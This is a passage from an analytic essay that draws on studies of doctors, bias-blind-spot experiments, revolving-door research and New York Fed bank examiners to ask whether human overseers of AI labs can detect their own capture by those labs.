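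In 1982 Avorn, Chen and Hartley instead looked for signs of advertising in what doctors believed. *What impact does pharmaceutical promotion have on attitudes and knowledge?*, a review by Norris and colleagues for the World Health Organization and the campaign group Health Action International, describes the study in detail. Avorn, Chen and Hartley chose two treatments that advertisements presented as effective. One was the painkiller propoxyphene, which research had found to be minimally effective. The other was a group of drugs called cerebral vasodilators, which doctors used for senile dementia without scientific evidence of benefit. A doctor's opinion of these treatments was therefore a clue to whether it came from advertisements or research.

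Most of the 85 Boston doctors in the survey said they relied mainly on academic sources and that advertisements and sales representatives had minimal influence on them, but their opinions of the two treatments tended to match the advertisements. Of the doctors who supported using vasodilators, 48% said scientific sources influenced them more than commercial ones.

A belief that matches an advertisement may have come from somewhere else. Norris and colleagues point out that more of the Boston doctors rated their own training and clinical experience as very important than rated either scientific or commercial sources that way. The theory behind the vasodilators had once been respectable, so some doctors may have learned it at medical school and kept believing it. Schwartz, Soumerai and Avorn later asked doctors why they prescribed these treatments and an overused antibiotic (*Physician motivations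 for nonscientific drug prescribing*, 1989). Clinical experience accounted for 26% of the answers and deliberate use of the placebo effect for 24%, and a doctor who prescribes a drug as a placebo knows that the advertisement is wrong.

Greenwood repeated the method with 332 English family doctors and four medicines. The shares who held the commercial view were 77%, 55%, 28% and 13%, so advertising does not always override science. The Boston study is better evidence that doctors can't reliably identify where their opinions come from than that those opinions came from advertisements.

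Another study in Norris and colleagues' review, by Spingarn and colleagues, suggests how doctors could miss a commercial influence. Hospital doctors who had attended a lecture on Lyme disease by a drug company's speaker were more likely than non-attenders to choose the company's expensive injected drug, even for mild cases where it was not the best choice and the speaker had not recommended it. Most of those who attended said they had not known that the speaker worked for a drug company, although the host had introduced him that way. The speaker had spent extra time on the rare complications that do need the injected drug, and a university lecturer who did the same might have had the same effect.

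Ziegler, Lew and Singer found 12 false statements in short talks that sales representatives gave over lunch. They later surveyed 27 doctors who had attended, and only seven remembered hearing a claim they knew to be false. A doctor who did not spot the error, or who has forgotten who gave the talk, has nothing to report in a survey about influence.

### An excuse that works on people who reject it

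Sah and Loewenstein (2010), in *Because I'm Worth It*, tested one way doctors might come to accept gifts they would otherwise refuse. They recruited 301 American residents in paediatrics and family medicine for what appeared to be a survey about quality of life and values. It included ten questions on dealings with industry, ranging from company-sponsored courses to gifts for personal use. A control group of 60 answered these questions first. Another 120 first answered questions about the sacrifices they had made for their training, such as lost sleep, low pay and debt. The remaining 121 answered the questions about sacrifices and then read that some physicians believe stagnant salaries and rising debt justify accepting gifts. These residents said whether they agreed before answering the questions about industry.

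In the control group, 21.7% of residents found gifts acceptable, compared with 47.5% of those who had first thought about their sacrifices and 60.3% of those who had also read the excuse. A computer had assigned residents to the groups at random, so the questions very likely caused the difference.

Most residents disagreed with the excuse, and their answers shifted more than those of residents who agreed with it. Residents who agreed found gifts acceptable whichever version of the survey they took, so their answers had less room to move. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that the justification may not be conscious, since most residents also denied that their working conditions were poor.

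The experiment is the best evidence here that something a doctor explicitly rejects as a reason can still move the doctor's judgment. But it measured residents' opinions about gifts, not whether they accepted gifts or which drugs they prescribed, and the residents did not say whether they thought the earlier questions had affected them. The wording of the excuse also implied that other physicians saw nothing wrong with gifts, which may have made some residents more willing to admit an opinion they already held. That would not explain the rise among residents who had only answered questions about sleep, pay and debt.

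### Unaware, or unwilling to admit it

Avorn, Chen and Hartley offered two explanations for their results. The doctors might not have known how advertising influenced them, or they might have known but been unwilling to admit it.

A doctor who denies being influenced may be lying or mistaken. The difference hardly affects how much weight to give the denial, but it does affect the remedy. Anonymity or a penalty for false statements might get a doctor to admit influence they are hiding, but neither would work on a doctor who is unaware of it.

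Doctors have reasons to hide what they believe about this influence. *General practitioners and sales representatives* (2022), a study based on interviews with French family doctors, describes sales visits as a taboo subject. Investigators in an earlier French survey disguised its purpose because so many doctors had refused to answer questions about the visits. Steinman and colleagues warn that doctors may give academic researchers the answers academics approve of.

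Steinman and colleagues studied forms that doctors had filled in after sales visits for a market research company, which paid them and promised confidentiality. The forms came to light through a lawsuit over the marketing of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug. They covered 116 visits, which typically lasted five minutes. In 46% of the forms where doctors answered a question about their future use of gabapentin, they expected to prescribe or recommend more of it, and none expected to use less.

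These doctors readily reported a change to a company that would not judge them for it, but that does not establish that doctors conceal influence from others. The form asked whether they would use more of the drug, not whether the representative had biased them, and they rated 65% of the visits as highly informative. A doctor who regards the visit as education could truthfully write "more" on the form and, a week later, truthfully tell a university researcher that promotions have no influence. That doctor has noticed the change and is hiding nothing, but may be wrong about whether the evidence justified it. The main message of 38% of the visits included a use that regulators had not approved, and doctors were about as likely to expect to use more gabapentin after those visits as after the others.

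Some doctors also avoid thinking about whether they are influenced. Chimonas, Brennan and Rothman (2007), in *Physicians and drug representatives*, held focus groups with doctors who understood the conflict of interest. According to Sah and Loewenstein's summary, the doctors coped by not thinking about it, denying that it affected their prescribing, disclaiming responsibility, or using techniques that they thought would undo any bias. Someone who avoids thinking about a conflict is not simply unaware of it, but is not lying about it either.

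Researchers could separate unawareness from concealment more clearly with a list experiment. Half of the doctors receive four harmless statements, and the other half receive the same four plus "Meals from drug companies have changed what I prescribe." Each doctor reports only how many of the statements are true, so nobody can tell what any individual admitted. If the averages were 1.9 and 2.3, about 40% of doctors would have counted the extra statement. If far fewer admitted it when asked directly, many must have been concealing it.

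Researchers could also offer doctors a prize for correctly predicting how their own prescribing of a drug will change after a company lunch. Doctors who knew about the effect would then have a reason to predict it. If doctors still predicted no change and their prescribing rose more than that of similar doctors who had no lunch, unawareness would be the better explanation.

Prescription records for each doctor would show whether a doctor's denial of being influenced is evidence that it's true. If doctors knew themselves perfectly, prescribing would rise after a payment only among those who admit to being influenced. If it rose equally among those who deny it, their denials would not be useful evidence.

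The existing studies fall well short of this. Orlowski and Wateska had no records for individual doctors, Avorn, Chen and Hartley did not know which advertisements their doctors had seen, and neither study gave doctors a reason to answer accurately. An experiment reported in Medindia's *Promotional Items From Drug Companies Influence Medical Students Attitudes* showed some students items with a cholesterol drug's logo, then measured students' unconscious attitudes to the drug so that it did not have to rely on what they admitted. Final-year students at the University of Miami became more favourable to the drug and those at the University of Pennsylvania less so, while third-year students did not change. The second step is therefore well supported if it means that doctors often deny influence and that their denials are a poor guide. The claim that they usually do not notice the influence is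 plausible but much less secure.

Some doctors notice a drug company's influence on them only after the tie has ended. One American doctor in Salmasi and colleagues' review had been reluctant to give up the clinic's cupboard of free samples. The doctor used to give a branded painkiller from it to patients who had no money, and thought this was kind. The patients often came back wanting the same brand, when ibuprofen would have worked. The doctor realised this only after the cupboard was gone and there was another way of prescribing to compare it with.

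## Why people miss bias in their own judgment

If doctors are a special case, their denials of influence are a poor guide to how overseers of AI labs see themselves. The third step of the argument requires a cause that also affects people in other roles. Reciprocity, motivated reasoning and reliance on introspection could be such causes. They differ in how much the affected person can notice.

### Reciprocity

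Reciprocity is the tendency to repay a favour, even when nobody has asked for repayment. Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt tested it in *You Owe Me* (2017), using a situation much like lobbying. Participants chose between two producers' products on behalf of a third person, who bore the consequences. A small gift from one producer made participants more likely to choose that producer's product, even though the gift carried no information about the product and the choice came at the third person's expense.

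The participants reciprocated even though they knew the producer meant the gift to influence them, so a gift can sway people who see why it was given. An overseer might recognize that a company gave them early access to win them over, yet wrongly believe it hasn't worked. But reciprocity cannot explain bias in someone who has received nothing from a company and merely identifies with it.

### Motivated reasoning

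Motivated reasoning means reaching the conclusion one prefers through arguments that seem sound. According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "may I believe this?" when evidence is welcome, and accept it for one decent reason, but ask "must I believe this?" when it is unwelcome, and reject it for one flaw. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, people used a paper strip to test themselves for a supposed enzyme deficiency. Those who got bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

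Evaluators can bias their results by repeating a test only when they dislike the outcome. This is hard for them to notice because repeating a test is good practice. Suppose a safety test lets an unsafe model pass 20% of the time by luck. An evaluator who runs it once will pass 20% of unsafe models. A second evaluator, who likes the lab, accepts every pass but looks into every failure, finds something that might have gone wrong, and reruns the test up to two more times. If the runs are independent, she will pass 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of unsafe models. She could truthfully defend each repeat, but her results are biased because she never repeats the test after a pass, and she has no reason to remember the repeats she didn't run.

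Intelligence seems to offer little protection against "myside bias", the tendency to generate and weigh evidence in favour of one's own position. A research review by Stanovich and colleagues (2013) found that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence.

### Introspection

People who want to know whether they are biased usually examine their motives and feelings. Wilson and Dunn argue in *Self-Knowledge* that much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness, including processes involved in forming attitudes. People can therefore miss the cause of a judgment when they examine their own thoughts.

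In the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two videos of a university instructor with a foreign accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant. Students in both groups were unaware that his manner had affected their opinion of the accent, and confidently said that the accent had made them like or dislike him. An evaluator who likes a lab's staff could make the same mistake and believe that she likes them because their safety work is good.

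Emily Pronin calls people's excessive trust in this kind of evidence the introspection illusion. Pronin (2009), in *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*, describes an experiment in which students at a selective American university read about a plan to deduct 20% from the admission scores of applicants from the Northeast. Of all the students, 91% opposed it. The experimenter had printed the materials on purple paper and told some students that the colour had been irritating people. Northeastern students who heard this rated themselves as less biased than those who did not. They apparently blamed the paper for annoyance that they would otherwise have taken as a sign of bias.

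If people detect bias by noticing an unpleasant feeling, they will miss any bias that comes with a pleasant feeling or none. An overseer would then probably miss any bias from a year of friendly lunches at a lab, since the lunches are unlikely to be unpleasant.

### The bias blind spot

The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias in others more readily than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross named it in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002). They described eight biases to 24 Stanford students, who rated their own susceptibility and the average American's on a scale from 1 to 9. The mean rating was 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

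Stanford students might well be less biased than the average American, so Pronin and colleagues asked another class to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap was smaller, but the students still rated themselves less biased, at 5.05 against 5.85 for their classmates. They did not claim to be better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination or nerves about public speaking, which people notice in themselves. In a survey at San Francisco airport, 76 travellers likewise considered themselves less prone than others to biases that are hard to notice, but equally prone to those that are easy to notice. The hard-to-notice biases were often more embarrassing, so vanity may explain part of the difference.

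In another experiment, people had a chance to admit a bias they had just shown. Of 91 students who rated themselves on traits such as dependability and selfishness, 79 rated themselves better than the average Stanford student. The students then read that 70–80% of people rate themselves as better than average, and said how an objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, only 24% said it would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves, while 63% said their ratings were accurate and 13% said they had been too modest. Some of the 79 may really have been better than average, but it is very unlikely that all of them were.

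Pronin and colleagues then gave a test of "social intelligence" to 20 pairs of students who did not know each other. They told one student in each pair, chosen at random, that he or she had done well, and told the other the opposite. In 15 pairs, the student with the high score rated the test as more valid, and the average ratings in those pairs were 4.53 and 2.13 out of 7. The researchers described the bias to the students and asked how much the scores had influenced each person's view of the test. On average, students rated the influence on their partners at 4.30 and on themselves at 3.57.

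The scores were invented, so the students who dismissed the test were closer to the truth than those who praised it. But the students who dismissed it were probably still biased, because students who received high scores thought much better of the same test.

### Motives against behaviour

Pronin and Matthew Kugler propose in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007) that people see bias in others but not in themselves because they judge themselves by their thoughts and others by their actions. In one of their experiments, which Pronin (2009) describes in detail, everyone who took a social intelligence test was told they had done badly. They then thought aloud about whether the test was valid and rated it. Observers saw the score and the rating. The more harshly a test-taker rated the test, the more biased observers considered that person (a correlation of 0.48). How biased test-takers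 considered themselves had little connection with how harshly they rated the test (0.17, not statistically significant).

Some observers also heard recordings of the test-takers' thoughts, but this did not change how biased they judged the test-takers to be. The recordings contained little evidence of bias, since only three of the 27 test-takers showed any awareness that they might be biased. The two correlations are imprecise with so few people, but a second experiment, on better-than-average ratings, produced the same pattern.

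An overseer and her critics can sincerely disagree about whether she is independent because they look at different evidence. She finds no wish to please the lab and concludes that she is unbiased, while her critics see that her reports have become milder and conclude that she is captured. Her motives may be as good as she thinks, but good motives are little evidence that her standards haven't moved. Milder reports are the relevant kind of evidence, although they could also mean that the lab has improved.

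### Replications and a dispute

The original samples were small, but the main finding has held up. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the 2002 studies in preregistered experiments with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States. Participants rated themselves as less biased than others by an average of one standard deviation, slightly more than in the original studies. Only 21% of participants in one sample and 18% in another admitted that they might have rated themselves too favourably. Unlike the Stanford students, participants also considered themselves less prone than others to faults such as procrastination. That gap was smaller than the one for biases, but it suggests that part of the blind spot is ordinary self-flattery.

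Clever people have the blind spot too. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich compared the size of people's blind spots with four measures of cognitive sophistication, including university entrance scores and a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers. People who scored higher had slightly larger blind spots, but were generally no less biased on the tasks that tested for the biases themselves. Other researchers did not always find a link between higher scores and larger blind spots, and the 2012 study used self-reported entrance scores.

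*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) measured ability directly in two experiments with 1,057 people in total. Again, people with higher ability had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments). In the second experiment they showed less bias on three of the six tasks, but this did not account for their larger blind spots. Higher ability therefore does not shrink the blind spot, and there is consistent but weak evidence that it makes the blind spot larger.

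Mandel and colleagues doubt that the blind spot is mainly a failure of self-knowledge. In a typical survey, the researcher first tells people that psychologists have found a certain bias, then asks how biased the average person is and how biased they are. A reasonable person will repeat the researcher's claim about people in general, but has learned nothing specific about themselves. This would explain why, in the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint of the scale, but only 50% rated themselves above it. It would also explain why people's ratings of themselves varied more than their ratings of others. In the original 2002 survey, students generally rated their own parents as no more biased than themselves, so the asymmetry may apply mainly to strangers.

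Support for the introspection explanation was also weaker in the second experiment. Participants said they had relied more on how people generally behave than on introspection, even when judging themselves. How much they favoured introspection when judging themselves explained only about 1% of the variation in their blind spots. But these results depend on participants' own reports of how they reached their judgments, which introspection may get wrong.

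The dispute mostly concerns surveys that ask about bias in general. It matters less for experiments in which people have just made a judgment and the researcher knows what influenced it. In one such experiment, people voted on ballot proposals with no obvious political leaning, each randomly labelled Democratic or Republican. Pronin (2009) reports that the labels heavily influenced votes, and that voters thought the labels had less influence on them than observers thought. Voters who had consciously thought about their party's position were more likely to admit its influence.

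### Assigning sides at random

If the cause is general, assigning people to a side at random should shift their judgment, even outside medicine. Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe a series of such experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Students played either an injured motorcyclist suing for $100,000 or the driver who had hit him. Both sides read the same case file, which the researchers had also given to a real judge. The students first guessed what the judge had awarded, earning a small bonus if they came within $5,000. They then tried to negotiate a settlement, and lost money if they delayed.

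The motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $14,500 more than the drivers'. The students had good reason to be accurate, because a poor guess cost them the bonus and could lead them to reject a good offer. In a later version, some students learned their role only after reading the file. These pairs failed to settle in 6% of cases, compared with 28% when students knew their role from the start. Knowing their role seems to have affected how students took in the evidence, not only what they said about it afterwards. An overseer who joins a lab's circle before reading its safety reports resembles the students who knew their role from the start.

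In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman tried to separate what people say for a client from what they believe. Participants valued a company while playing roles such as the buyer's or the seller's auditor. They gave a public assessment and then a private one, with a reward for accuracy. Their private assessments still favoured their client, and the researchers concluded that participants believed their biased assessments. An earlier article on this line of research, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore's *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), reported that sellers' auditors valued the company about 30% higher than buyers' auditors did.

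Students playing auditors for an hour might be easier to sway than professionals with reputations to protect. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose profession advises courts on how dangerous offenders are. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The experts came from 15 states for free training in two risk assessments, and returned about three weeks later to score files for $100 each. A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and claimed to work for the prosecution or the defence. Everyone then scored the same three main files, and some also scored a fourth. Only four experts guessed that the legal case was fictitious.

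One of the assessments, the PCL-R, measures psychopathy on a 40-point scale. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave each of the three main offenders about three points more, on average, than those who thought they were working for the defence. Murrie and colleagues also compared every possible pair of opposing experts, as a court might. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large in that direction in fewer than 3% of pairs. The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders did not explain the differences.

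The lawyers in this study could not choose experts who already agreed with them, as lawyers often do, and both sides paid the same fee, so neither selection nor pay explains the gap. The remaining possible causes are the side each expert worked for and the short talk with that side's lawyer. Murrie and colleagues had no group of experts working for neither side, so they could not tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. Some experts may also have knowingly favoured their client in the hope of more work, since nobody rewarded them for accuracy.

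Murrie had the impression that most of the experts had not noticed their own bias. "Most expert witnesses believe they perform their job objectively," he told the Association for Psychological Science for *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The researchers later sent the experts their scores so they could compare themselves with the others. According to Murrie's account in Pacific Standard, experts in public jobs thought private practitioners were at risk, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected the experienced. This evidence is anecdotal, but it closely resembles what doctors say about their colleagues.

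These experiments support the third step. Randomly assigned roles shifted the judgments of students and experienced professionals in bargaining, accounting and forensic psychology, and at least some of the people affected believed what they said. The experiments are less useful for estimating the size of the shift in other settings. They also gave people an explicit side to serve, whereas an AI lab's overseer is supposed to serve the public.

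### Warnings and rewards

Telling people about the bias may not reduce it. Babcock and Loewenstein explained it to some of their students before the negotiation, but the gap between the two sides' guesses did not shrink, and the pairs were no more likely to settle. The students used what they had learned to predict bias in their opponents, but did not apply it to themselves. More generally, Pronin (2009) describes the results of warning people about biases as mixed.

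Paying for accuracy did not remove the bias from the students' guesses or from the private judgments of the auditors studied by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman. The sums were small, and larger rewards might make people work harder. But someone who sincerely holds a biased view already expects to win the reward, so they have little reason to change their answer.

Pronin and Kugler had more success with a different kind of warning. They had students read an article about how often unconscious influences affect judgment and how poorly introspection detects them. The students then rated their susceptibility to various biases in what they thought was a separate study. Those who had read the article considered themselves as biased as their classmates, while students who had read an unrelated article still considered themselves less biased.

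The article made the students' claims more modest, but the experiment did not test whether it made their judgments less biased. An evaluator who learns that she would not notice her own bias has good reason to accept an outside check, but she still does not know which of her findings to change, or by how much.

### Techniques for correcting oneself

Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a more specific instruction in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. The researchers asked some readers to be as objective and unbiased as possible. This did not help, and they still rated the study they agreed with as better. Bias largely disappeared among readers who were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it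 had produced the opposite result.

A related technique worked in Babcock and Loewenstein's negotiations. When students listed the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining, the gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $22,000 to under $5,000, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Asking students to write the best arguments for their opponent's case did not help. An evaluator could therefore list the ways her conclusion might be wrong before she calls a lab's safeguards robust. This helps her judge the evidence she already has, but it is less likely to make her request logs she hadn't thought of.

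Writing down standards in advance prevents people from adjusting them to fit the result they want. In Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen's *Constructed Criteria* (2005), people chose between a man and a woman for police chief. They gave more weight to street experience when the man had more of it, and more weight to formal education when he had more of that. When they committed to criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared. Pronin (2009) notes that the people most confident of their own objectivity had been especially likely to discriminate.

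Murrie's experiment also hints that fixed standards help. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* notes that taking a side had a smaller effect on the other risk assessment, the Static-99R, which is more structured and requires less subjective judgment. The effect did not disappear, and the two assessments differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than Uhlmann and Cohen's.

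The evaluator called one model's safeguards "inadequate" and a later model's "robust", although both failed in 12 of 200 attempts. If she had written in her first month that more than ten failures would make any model's safeguards inadequate, she could not have changed her verdict without noticing. She might still have had a good reason to change it, such as the second filter, but she would have had to state that reason. A written standard is less useful when it contains words like "robust" that she can reinterpret later, or when a new model has risks she did not foresee.

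An overseer can also replace the lab's name in her draft with that of a rival where she has no friends, and ask whether she would write the same sentence. The evidence for this is indirect. Lord, Lepper and Preston had readers imagine that the same study had produced a different result, not that it concerned a different company, and the readers' bias came from strong opinions rather than ties. The technique also relies on the overseer's imagination, and if a year at the lab has changed what she considers normal, she may excuse the same conduct at the other lab too. It should therefore work better at catching favouritism than at showing her that her standards have loosened overall.

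Hiding a lab's name is safer than imagining a different one. Pronin (2009) gives the examples of teachers who mark papers without seeing the names and orchestras that audition players behind a curtain. They can guard against their bias without feeling it. But an evaluator who has worked inside a lab will usually recognise its model, so someone else may have to do the blind reading.

People can also examine their past behaviour instead of relying on introspection. In research by Roger Buehler and colleagues, students underestimated how long their projects would take, partly because they focused on their good intentions. Their predictions improved when the researchers told them to focus on how similar work had gone before. An overseer may likewise learn more by rereading her old reports than by asking herself whether she still feels independent.

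These techniques depend on the overseer choosing to use them, and someone who feels objective has little reason to do so. They can also lead an evaluator who wants to prove her independence to be harsher than the evidence warrants. No experiment described here tested the techniques on people with long-standing ties to the organisation they were judging.

### What a statement of independence is worth

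A claim of independence is weak evidence if captured overseers make it almost as often as independent ones, but an admission of influence can be much stronger evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98 of 100 independent overseers say they are independent, and so do 90 of 100 captured ones. Of the 188 who say this, 98 are independent, or about 52%, compared with 50% of the whole group.

The other 12 admit to some influence. Ten of them are captured, so an admission raises the probability of capture from 50% to about 83%. The remaining two are independent but wrongly believe they have been influenced, perhaps because they are unusually scrupulous.

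In general, the odds after an answer equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often one group gives that answer as the other. The ratio is 98/90, or about 1.09, for a claim of independence and 10/2, or 5, for an admission. If nearly all outside evaluators publish statements that they are independent, those statements will also have a ratio close to 1.

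Nobody knows the true percentages for AI overseers. If captured overseers admitted influence as often as the Stanford students admitted overrating themselves (24%), an overseer's claim of independence would raise the probability that they are independent only to about 56%. Asking the same person every year would add little, because the answers would all come from the same belief.

Admissions of capture are valuable but rare, and overseers will make fewer of them if they are punished for it. If a lab's critics treat every admission as a confession of wrongdoing, or an oversight body dismisses anyone who makes one, captured overseers who have noticed a change in themselves will learn to keep quiet.

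## Whether the evidence from medicine applies to AI oversight

The fourth step of the argument is that AI overseers have the relevant kind of ties. Many overseers have ties to labs, but mostly not the ties that researchers have measured in doctors. An evaluator is more likely to depend on a lab for access, hope for a job there or have friends on its staff than to meet its sales representative over a $16 lunch. Evaluators also make far fewer decisions than doctors, and often nobody can say what the right decision was. Researchers have also studied how ties affect the work of patent examiners, credit analysts, government lawyers and bank supervisors, who resemble AI overseers more closely than doctors do in some of these ways.

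### The prospect of a job

Officials often leave to work for the companies they oversaw, or for those companies' lawyers. Before they leave, they might go easy on a future employer, or work harder to show how good they are.

The most detailed evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) matched about a million applications to the examiners who decided them and the firms that filed them, then traced which examiners the firms later hired.

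Examiners granted 63% of applications. According to the paper's 2024 revision, examiners who later joined a law firm had granted that firm's applications at a rate 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher than other firms'. The 8.5-point estimate adjusts for each examiner's usual leniency and each firm's usual success rate. The office assigns applications within a specialty more or less at random, so examiners could not simply have picked easy cases from firms they liked.

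An examiner who thought highly of a firm might both approve its applications and want to work there, without the job prospect affecting any decision. Tabakovic and Wollmann give several reasons to doubt that this explains the whole gap. Examiners were about five points more generous to other firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer. Favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left had granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to find work, but examiners who stayed at the office had not. Patents that examiners granted to a future employer later received 21–27% fewer citations, which suggests the examiners had lowered their standards.

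The records do not show whether the examiners knew they were doing this. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that an explicit deal, a tacit understanding and a social norm would all produce the same pattern, though they think explicit deals are less likely. The study is therefore strong evidence that a tie can shift professional judgment, but it does not show whether people notice the shift.

Credit analysts also favour future employers. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared analysts' ratings of companies with other agencies' ratings. Analysts who were about to join a company they rated had inflated its rating, but not those of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation.

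The prospect of a job can also improve an analyst's work. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings from 2000 to 2009. About 27% of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals Moody's rated. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get such a job. Using changes in the banks' demand for staff, Kempf estimated that a rise of one standard deviation in the chance of a job improved accuracy by 38–44%. General optimism did not help an analyst get hired, but optimism about one bank's deals did raise the chance of a job at that bank.

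Job prospects at private law firms seem to have encouraged government lawyers to be tougher. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) studied 336 lawyers who worked on 284 accounting cases for the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the SEC referred the case to criminal prosecutors and whether it charged the chief executive. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms, and those who joined firms specialising in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Damages were 28% higher for lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation than for those who joined a typical firm. Some lawyers, such as those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, showed signs of leniency, but only on some of the measures.

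Much of the difference may come from what the employer wants in a recruit. A firm that defends clients against the SEC has good reason to hire someone who has been a tough opponent. An AI lab might hire an evaluator because she found flaws that its own staff had missed. The prospect of a job could then make her more thorough in general but gentler with the lab she most wants to join, as Kempf found among the analysts. She would know that she wanted the job, so this tie is easier to notice than the influence of a pleasant lunch, but she could still misjudge how it affected her report.

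deHaan and colleagues could not see investigations that ended without charges, so a lawyer who went easy on a company by dropping its case would not appear in their data. An evaluator could similarly leave out a test that she expected the lab to fail. Her published findings might be accurate and even severe, and the omission would still favour the lab.

### Identifying with the industry

An overseer can favour an industry without wanting a job in it. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, surveyed 254 supervisors at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch financial markets authority. To measure how strongly supervisors identified with the financial sector, they asked questions such as whether criticism of the sector felt like a personal insult and whether supervisors said "we" when talking about it. Supervisors who had worked longer in the sector before joining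 their agency identified slightly more with the sector (a correlation of 0.17).

When Veltrop and de Haan controlled for how strongly supervisors identified with being a supervisor, those who identified with the sector also rated their own performance lower. This link disappeared among supervisors with a strong professional identity, so Veltrop and de Haan recommend training and professional groups to strengthen that identity.

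This is weak evidence of capture. The supervisors estimated how their boss would rate them at tasks such as completing their duties, and nobody measured whether they were lenient. A captured supervisor might well give herself a high rating, since she sees nothing wrong with her work. The simple correlation between identification and performance was also close to zero (−0.05). In a separate paper, Veltrop and colleagues tested leniency more directly, using an experiment and a survey at two Dutch agencies. They found that supervisors who identified with the sector were more lenient, and that a strong professional identity weakened the link between earlier industry experience and leniency.

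Identity might also help explain where SEC lawyers work after they leave the agency. A writer for ProMarket found that none of the enforcement lawyers identified as working at the SEC in 2015 had left to bring traditional shareholder lawsuits, although the agency's leaders have long called such lawsuits an "essential supplement" to its work. The writer suggested cultural capture as a possible reason, but the figures alone can't rule out other explanations, such as which firms were recruiting.

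AI oversight meets most of the conditions under which Kwak expects cultural capture to matter. The issues are technical, the labs have high status, and evaluators often have the same training and social circle as the people whose work they test. Overseers can also share the purpose of labs that present themselves as developing AI safely. These ties are more likely than a job prospect to influence an overseer without her noticing, because absorbing a lab's outlook may feel to her like simply coming to understand the field.

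### Resident examiners at the New York Fed

People now compare embedded AI evaluators to bank examiners, some of whom work inside the banks they supervise. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York oversees many of the largest American banks. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to investigate how well its supervision worked and why it had failed to foresee the financial crisis. According to ProPublica, Beim could question anyone, as long as the results stayed secret.

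After interviews with dozens of employees, Beim concluded that examiners were afraid to contradict their bosses, that layers of review weakened their findings, and that supervisors deferred too much to banks. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim put the remark in a footnote and refused senior officials' request to remove it. He recommended hiring outspoken experts and assessing staff on their willingness to disagree with their managers. The official inquiry into the crisis made the report public in 2011, along with hundreds of other documents.

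The New York Fed began placing more specialists inside the largest banks. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with regulations. She joined the Fed in October 2011 and was assigned to Goldman Sachs. Worried by what she saw there, she secretly taped about 46 hours of meetings.

Some of the recordings concern a deal from January 2012. Goldman agreed to hold shares for the Spanish bank Santander for a few years, which reduced the capital Santander needed. Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman, put the fee at $40 million and called the deal "legal but shady". Segarra found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get a statement of "no objection" from the New York Fed. When the team raised it, a Goldman executive replied that the clause was only for the firm's own benefit, and the examiners moved on. Afterwards one examiner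 worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from volunteering information. The team later discussed sending a letter of concern that would not oblige Goldman to do anything.

The examiners' caution may have had a legitimate reason. The New York Fed's general counsel had warned Silva not to claim powers the Fed did not have, the deal appeared legal, and Goldman itself had told the examiners about it. Silva also believed the questioning had made Goldman's executives nervous enough to think twice next time. We cannot tell from the tapes what examiners without the tie would have done.

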